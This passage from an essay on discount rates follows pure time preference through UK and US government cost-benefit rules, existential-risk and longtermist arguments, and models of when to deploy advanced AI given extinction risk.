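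The wrinkle example is effective partly because of the word "forever". Half of the weighted loss falls after about the year 2890, so the answer depends on nobody finding a cheap remedy in nearly nine hundred years. A government that gave later people full weight would also not pay 56 percent if it could help them more cheaply, and £1 invested now at 3 percent becomes about £369 in two centuries. The best response to the wrinkle may therefore be a fund, which defenders of the descriptive approach would also recommend.

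Market returns help a government find the cheapest way to benefit later people, but they do not determine how much those people count. Nordhaus found that Stern's near-zero δ led to a climate policy close to his own once he raised η enough to match observed returns. An economist can therefore match market returns without giving later welfare less weight, by assuming that extra consumption is worth much less to richer people.

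If a government rejects a project because private investment pays more, later people benefit only if someone makes the investment and earlier generations don't spend it. No one can guarantee that a fund will last two centuries, because any government in that time might use the money for something else. Money also can't compensate people for some harms, such as death. When the investment is real and money can compensate for the harm, proponents of the descriptive approach are right to insist on comparing returns. An analyst can do this directly by adding the lost private returns to the project's costs.

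Existing markets also leave out future people, whose interests are at stake. As Cowen recounts it, Broome imagined a trust that borrows against the earnings of future generations and bids on their behalf for resources today, such as a cleaner environment. Broome thought that the interest rate would end up close to its present level, but only after later people had acquired a larger share of resources. He concluded that governments should use a rate below the market's. Cowen objects that the trust would need an interest rate to convert future earnings into money today, and that the thought experiment leaves open whether to use the rate from before or after the trust starts bidding. This is a fair criticism of Broome's method, but it also makes it harder to treat today's market rate as the preference of everyone affected.

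### What experts and governments use

Economists disagree about pure time preference less than the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus might suggest. In *Discounting Disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 200 experts, mostly economists who had published on discounting. The mean recommended rate of pure time preference was 1.1 percent a year, the median was 0.5 percent, and the most common answer was zero. More than three quarters would accept a discount rate of 2 percent on safe projects. Nesje and colleagues (2023) put similar questions to philosophers and found that philosophers and economists supported similar climate policies for different reasons.

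Millner and Heal doubt that further argument will resolve the disagreement. They criticise the market approach even where markets work perfectly, but also think the ethical approach leaves hard questions about what a planner should value. They propose combining several reasonable views of how to weigh welfare over time. This may help a government that must choose a rate, though a weighted average of zero and 3 percent does not show which view is correct.

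Britain's Treasury based its discount rate on private-sector returns until 2003, when it adopted a rate of 3.5 percent built from the Ramsey formula. That rate lasted until 2026. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom 2026), which the Treasury commissioned, recommended 3 percent, and the Chancellor confirmed the change in the Budget, according to *Treasury updates 25-year-old investment rule* (University of York 2026). Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part.

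Freeman and Groom, who also worked on the 2018 survey, kept δ at 0.5 percent. They set η at 1.25 and growth at 1.5 percent, then subtracted 0.5 percent for the possibility of economic disasters:

0.5 + (1.25 × 1.5) − 0.5 = 1.875 percent

They rounded this to 2 percent after comparing it with other evidence, including the real yield on long-dated government bonds, which was also about 2 percent. The 3 percent headline rate includes another 1 percent for the risk that a typical project will do badly when the economy does. For safe investments in Britain, the ethical and market approaches now give nearly the same rate. They still differ on the addition for risk, which Freeman and Groom estimate at about 0.5 percent from welfare economics and 1.9 percent from markets.

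The review also proposed lower rates for later years, as the old schedule did:

| Years from now | Old UK rate | Review's rate for standard projects | Review's rate for protection against disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 31–75 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 76–125 | 2.5% | 2.25% | 0.75% |

On the standard schedule, a benefit in a hundred years would count for about a thirteenth as much as one today, up from a twentieth. Pure time preference accounts for little of this discounting, since a rate of 0.5 percent a year shrinks a benefit by a factor of only 1.6 over a century. The last column covers projects such as pandemic preparedness, which pay off most when society is doing badly. Respondents to a new survey for the review strongly favoured rates that decline with time, and many expected economic growth to slow over the next century.

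Several of these recommendations come close to what Parfit asked for. For projects that affect later generations, Freeman and Groom want officials to report the undiscounted benefits and costs at each date, so that others can discuss fairness separately. Beyond 125 years, they would drop the standard rates and assess welfare directly. They would also end the separate 1.5 percent rate for health, which the Treasury had justified by arguing that richer people do not gain less from being healthy. Officials would instead raise the money value of health over time. If that value rose by 2 percent a year, a 3 percent discount rate would shrink later health benefits by only about 1 percent a year. But the formula would still include a positive δ, and Freeman and Groom admit that there is little good evidence on society's preferences about it.

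A lower discount rate raises the present value of distant costs as well as distant benefits. In the UK Parliament's *Chagos Islands* (2026), a member asked how the new rate affected the cost of Britain's 99-year agreement with Mauritius. The minister, Uma Kumaran, answered that the rate used to calculate the present value had changed, but the payments had not and would still average £101 million a year in today's money. Ninety-nine such payments are worth about £2.8 billion today at a constant rate of 3.5 percent, and about £3.2 billion at 3 percent.

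The United States has moved in the opposite direction. In 2023 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets the rules for federal cost-benefit analysis, revised Circular A-4, its guidance on regulation. The revision replaced rates of 7 percent for effects on investment and 3 percent for effects on consumption with a single rate of 2 percent, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. OMB withdrew the revision in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). Two months later, Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, restored the 1992 guidance on federal programmes, which has a standard rate of 7 percent. OMB (2026) updated the rates for leases and cost-effectiveness comparisons in March, but these do not apply to regulation or to cost-benefit analysis of public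 investment.

A benefit a hundred years away counts for about a seventh of its size at a discount rate of 2 percent, but for less than one eight-hundredth at 7 percent. The 2003 circular lets agencies add a calculation at a "lower but positive" rate when a rule has important effects on later generations, but it does not suggest a rate of zero, even for lives.

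## From equal weight to existential risk and AI

The half a percent of pure time preference in Britain's official discount rate makes little difference over a century, but over the whole human future it removes nearly everything. Suppose that each year of human life has equal value for as long as humanity lasts, and that humanity has a constant hazard rate h, meaning the yearly probability that it dies out. An analyst who also discounts welfare at δ gives each year less weight than the year before, by a proportion of about δ + h. All the years together are then worth

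1/(δ + h)

years like the present one. The table shows the total for several values of each.

| Pure time preference (δ) | h = 0.01% | h = 0.1% | h = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.5% | 196 | 167 | 67 |
| 1% | 99 | 91 | 50 |
| 5% | 20 | 20 | 17 |

If humanity's annual risk of extinction (h) is 0.01 percent and the discount rate (δ) is zero, 95 percent of the future's total value lies more than 500 years away. With δ at 1 percent, that share falls below 1 percent. But if the annual extinction risk is 1 percent, lowering δ from 1 percent to zero only doubles the value of the future, because the future will probably be short.

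The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord wrote *The Precipice* (2020) about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. According to *The discount rate is not zero*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord discounts the future only for the "catastrophe rate", which corresponds to h. The post criticizes writers for often projecting a vast future but rarely calculating its expected value.

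Some comparisons do not depend on the discount rate δ, and Ord looks for a class of them in *Robust Longterm Comparisons*. For example, a 1 percent chance of extinction this year reduces the future's total expected value by 1 percent, and so does environmental damage that makes every year from now on 1 percent worse. These two losses are equal at any discount rate. The rate matters when an analyst compares either loss with a benefit that goes only to people now.

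### Why extinction might be much worse than near-extinction

At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thinks most people see the greatest difference between peace and the war with survivors. He believes the difference between the two wars is "very much greater", because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years.

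Parfit's ranking depends on the discount rate, and a small pure time preference is enough to reverse it. Suppose the survivors remain at 1 percent of the old population for 500 years and then recover completely, and count only the value of the years people live. With h at 0.01 percent and δ at zero, peace is worth 10,000 present years and the war with survivors leaves about 9,500. That war loses about 500 years, and killing the survivors too would lose the other 9,500. At δ = 1 percent, peace is worth 99 years and the war with survivors leaves fewer than two, so killing the first 99 percent causes nearly all the loss.

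In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) argues that utilitarians should put safety ahead of developing technology as fast as possible, even though delay could lose a vast number of lives. If ten billion people could live around each star in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, every second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now might speed up or delay settlement by years or decades. If settlement would last a billion years, raising the probability that it happens by one percentage point is worth as much as ten million years of it.

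Bostrom assumes that value adds up across people and that later value counts in full, though he thinks the argument could still hold with some discounting. If the discount rate is constant, it must be very low. At δ = 1 percent, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth a delay of only a year or two. A discount that levels off, as Mogensen's discount for kinship does, would leave the argument mostly intact, because later lives would vastly outweigh earlier ones even if each counted for only 1/500 as much.

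Cowen and Parfit's essay shares a premise with longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, but that does not make it longtermism's source. Parfit published his comparison of the wars eight years before the essay, and Bostrom cites the utilitarian philosopher Richard Brandt on discounting, not Cowen and Parfit. The essay's clearest direct influence is on Cowen's later work.

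### What else longtermism needs

Cowen and Parfit's examples, such as the young person killed by Cleopatra's dessert, involve harm to people who will exist, whereas extinction prevents people from existing. Someone could give every future person's welfare full weight and still see no loss if there are no future people. On this "person-affecting" view, Bostrom wrote in 2003, extinction would be bad only because it made past or present lives worse. If there were almost no chance that anyone then alive would live to benefit from space settlement, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of some six billion people, a loss in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease. But Bostrom thought it rash to put that chance below about 1 percent, since medical advances might halt ageing. People who survived that long might have enormously long and good lives, so losing the chance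 could matter even more than losing the 40 years.

Parfit thought that a moral theory must address the value of extra lives, but admitted that he had not found a satisfactory one. He wanted to avoid what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population with excellent lives. *The Precipice* discusses discounting and the value of extra lives separately. *Book review*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that one appendix argues against discounting the future and another against theories that treat future lives as irrelevant. In the second appendix, *Population ethics and existential risk*, Ord (2020) objects that person-affecting views have trouble explaining why it matters to avoid creating lives full of suffering.

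Longtermists usually also assume that value adds up, so that a trillion good lives are far better than a billion. Parfit's comparison of the wars doesn't need this assumption. He expected support from classical utilitarians, but also from people who care little about total happiness and most about science, art and moral progress, since the greatest achievements may be still to come. Bostrom's exchange of one percentage point for ten million years would be harder to defend on that basis, because it isn't clear that achievements accumulate in proportion to time.

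People also need to be able to predict how their actions will affect the distant future. In *Stubborn Attachments*, Cowen points out that if Hitler's father had come to bed one second later, a different child would have been conceived and history would probably have gone differently. Ordinary actions today will have equally large effects that nobody can foresee. Extinction is easier to reason about because it is permanent. If a policy prevents extinction this century, it makes a difference to every later century in which people live as a result, even if nobody can predict what those people will do.

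The size of that difference depends on the risks humanity faces afterwards. Suppose a policy could remove all risk of extinction for the next hundred years and leave the later risk at h. The value of the future would rise from 1/h present years to 100 + 1/h, a gain of one century's worth of value however high h is. That gain is large, but far smaller than the astronomical figures in Bostrom's paper. People who think extinction very likely therefore cannot simply infer that preventing it this century has astronomical value. If the danger stays as high as they believe, something else will probably kill the people they save, or their descendants.

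Longtermists can reply that the danger may be temporary. If extinction risk is 0.2 percent a year forever, halving it for a century adds about 48 present years. If the risk instead falls to 0.01 percent after that century, the same halving adds about 870. People might become safer by settling other planets, so that no single disaster could reach them all. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could help humanity avoid wars and new biological weapons if its goals matched ours. He also describes a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which richer societies spend more on safety, so faster growth shortens the dangerous period.

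These are reasons to think that risk could fall, but the argument works only if risk falls very far and stays low for thousands of years. If risk fell only to 0.1 percent, halving it this century would add about 90 years, not 870. New technology could also bring new dangers, as Bostrom expects. The case for treating this century's risk as overwhelmingly important depends heavily on the yearly risk of extinction in the year 5000, and nobody has good evidence about that.

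### Cowen's case for growth

In his 2007 article, Cowen quotes the passage about Cleopatra and argues that distance in time alone should never make a catastrophe insignificant. Economists often use uncertainty about the correct discount rate to derive a rate that declines over time. If the rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 5 percent, a dollar in a hundred years is worth either 37 cents or less than one cent today. The average is about 19 cents, which corresponds to a rate below 2 percent, and this rate moves closer to 1 percent the further ahead one looks. Cowen objects that even a declining rate, if it always stays positive, lets one life today outweigh the survival of the world at some distant date.

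Many opponents of discounting would not expect Cowen's political conclusion that governments should "maximize the rate of sustainable economic growth", perhaps within limits set by human rights. His measure of growth includes leisure and the environment. Small differences in growth compound, just as discount rates do. Cowen notes that if the American economy had grown by one percentage point less each year from 1870 to 1990, the United States would have been no richer in 1990 than Mexico was. In *Stubborn Attachments*, he compares growth to the economist Frank Knight's Crusonia plant, an imaginary crop that produces more every year without anyone tending it.

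Bostrom and Cowen both give later welfare full weight, but Bostrom puts safety first and Cowen puts growth first. The choice depends largely on how long extra wealth keeps making people better off. People become a hundred times richer in 156 years at 3 percent growth and in 233 years at 2 percent. If welfare stops rising at that level of wealth, faster growth lets people reach maximum welfare 77 years sooner. That gain is less than 1 percent of a future worth 10,000 years at maximum welfare, so one extra percentage point of extinction risk would cancel it. Cowen's argument is stronger if wealth has no ceiling, but diminishing returns still weaken it. At η = 1.5, the value Arrow used, welfare approaches a ceiling even if wealth grows without limit, and becoming a hundred times richer covers nine tenths of the distance to it.

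Cowen supports growth only if it can continue, and he calls the end of the world a terrible event however far away it is. His view conflicts most with Bostrom's when a technology might raise both growth and the risk of extinction, as advanced AI could.

### Discounting a catastrophe from AI

Discounting has little effect on the weight of a catastrophe that may happen soon. At 5 percent a year, a death five years from now keeps 78 percent of its weight. Suppose a policy lowers the probability that AI kills everyone in five years by one percentage point. With about eight billion people alive, the policy saves 80 million lives on average, which discounting reduces to the equivalent of about 63 million. Someone who values a life at $4 million should be willing to spend $4,000 per person to reduce everyone's risk by one in a thousand, even if they count only people alive today.

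The same discount rate removes nearly all the value of later generations. With h at 0.01 percent, the future after those five years is worth almost 10,000 present years at δ = 0 and about 16 at δ = 5 percent. People who reject Cowen and Parfit's argument therefore still have strong reasons to prevent a catastrophe from AI. Pure time preference has a larger effect on how long they should be willing to wait for a safer system.

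A simplified example shows how the discount rate, δ, affects the case for delaying advanced AI. Suppose nearly all future value comes after a successful transition to advanced AI, and that each year of waiting carries an extinction risk h from other causes. A one-year delay reduces the value of everything after the transition by a proportion of about δ + h, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the probability of success by a larger proportion. If h is 0.01 percent and the chance of success is 80 percent, the delay would have to raise that chance to about 84 percent at δ = 5 percent, but only to 80.008 percent at δ = 0.

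Binder's 2021 model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, leads to much the same rule with δ set to zero. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most tasks.) In Bostrom's summary, the best time to deploy is when the proportional yearly improvement in safety has fallen to the level of the background risk. Binder was surprised by how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. In the simplified example, if the background risk is 0.5 percent a year and the risk from AI falls by a tenth each year, deployment becomes worthwhile once the risk from AI is about 4.5 percent.

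In a 2024 model that Bostrom also describes, the economist Charles Jones has a utilitarian planner decide how long to run AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends strongly on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If people already gain little from becoming richer, growth is a poor reason to risk their lives. The planner accepts much more risk if AI also lowers ordinary death rates, because people then gain extra years of life too.

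### Whose future decides the timing

In his own 2026 model, Bostrom leaves out future generations. He takes a person-affecting view and considers what would be best for people alive today, who can expect to live another 40 years on average. He assumes that if superintelligence goes well, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then increase average life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97 percent, since 3 percent of 1,400 years is slightly more than 40.

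Discounting greatly lowers the highest acceptable risk in Bostrom's model. At a discount rate of 3 percent, 40 expected years are worth about 18 present years and 1,400 are worth about 33, so the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 percent to 44 percent. Discounting lowers the value of the extra centuries but hardly changes the loss from dying soon. Cowen and Parfit did not challenge this kind of discounting, which applies within people's own lives.

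Discounting has the opposite effect if life after the transition is much better as well as longer, because waiting postpones the improvement. The table applies Bostrom's equations and the rule from the simplified example to a risk of catastrophe that starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. The last row assumes a background extinction risk of 0.01 percent a year.

| What counts | Best wait without discounting | Best wait at 3% |
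|---|---|---|
| People alive today, if life becomes longer but no better | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| People alive today, if life also becomes vastly better | 9.1 years | 3.6 years |
| All future people, if nearly all value comes after the transition | 59 years | 7.7 years |

Without discounting, the longest wait is more than six times the shortest, and the difference comes from whose lives count. People alive today lose a great deal by waiting because many will die before the wait ends. But their deaths do not reduce the long future that a safe transition makes possible for humanity as a whole. A 3 percent discount rate cuts the longest wait to less than eight years, so equal weight for later people matters most to those who also think creating them is good.

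The 59-year wait also depends on safety improving at a constant pace. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after researchers have a system capable of superintelligence, when they can test it directly, and then to slow. In his more detailed models, the best choice is often a pause of months or a few years at that stage. In many cases he would hurry to reach that capability, since delaying before then would lead to more deaths and improve safety less.

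Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, criticises Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In a note to an online version of the paper, he says he had also planned to study timing from the standpoint of reducing existential risk, but left this for later work that he might never do.
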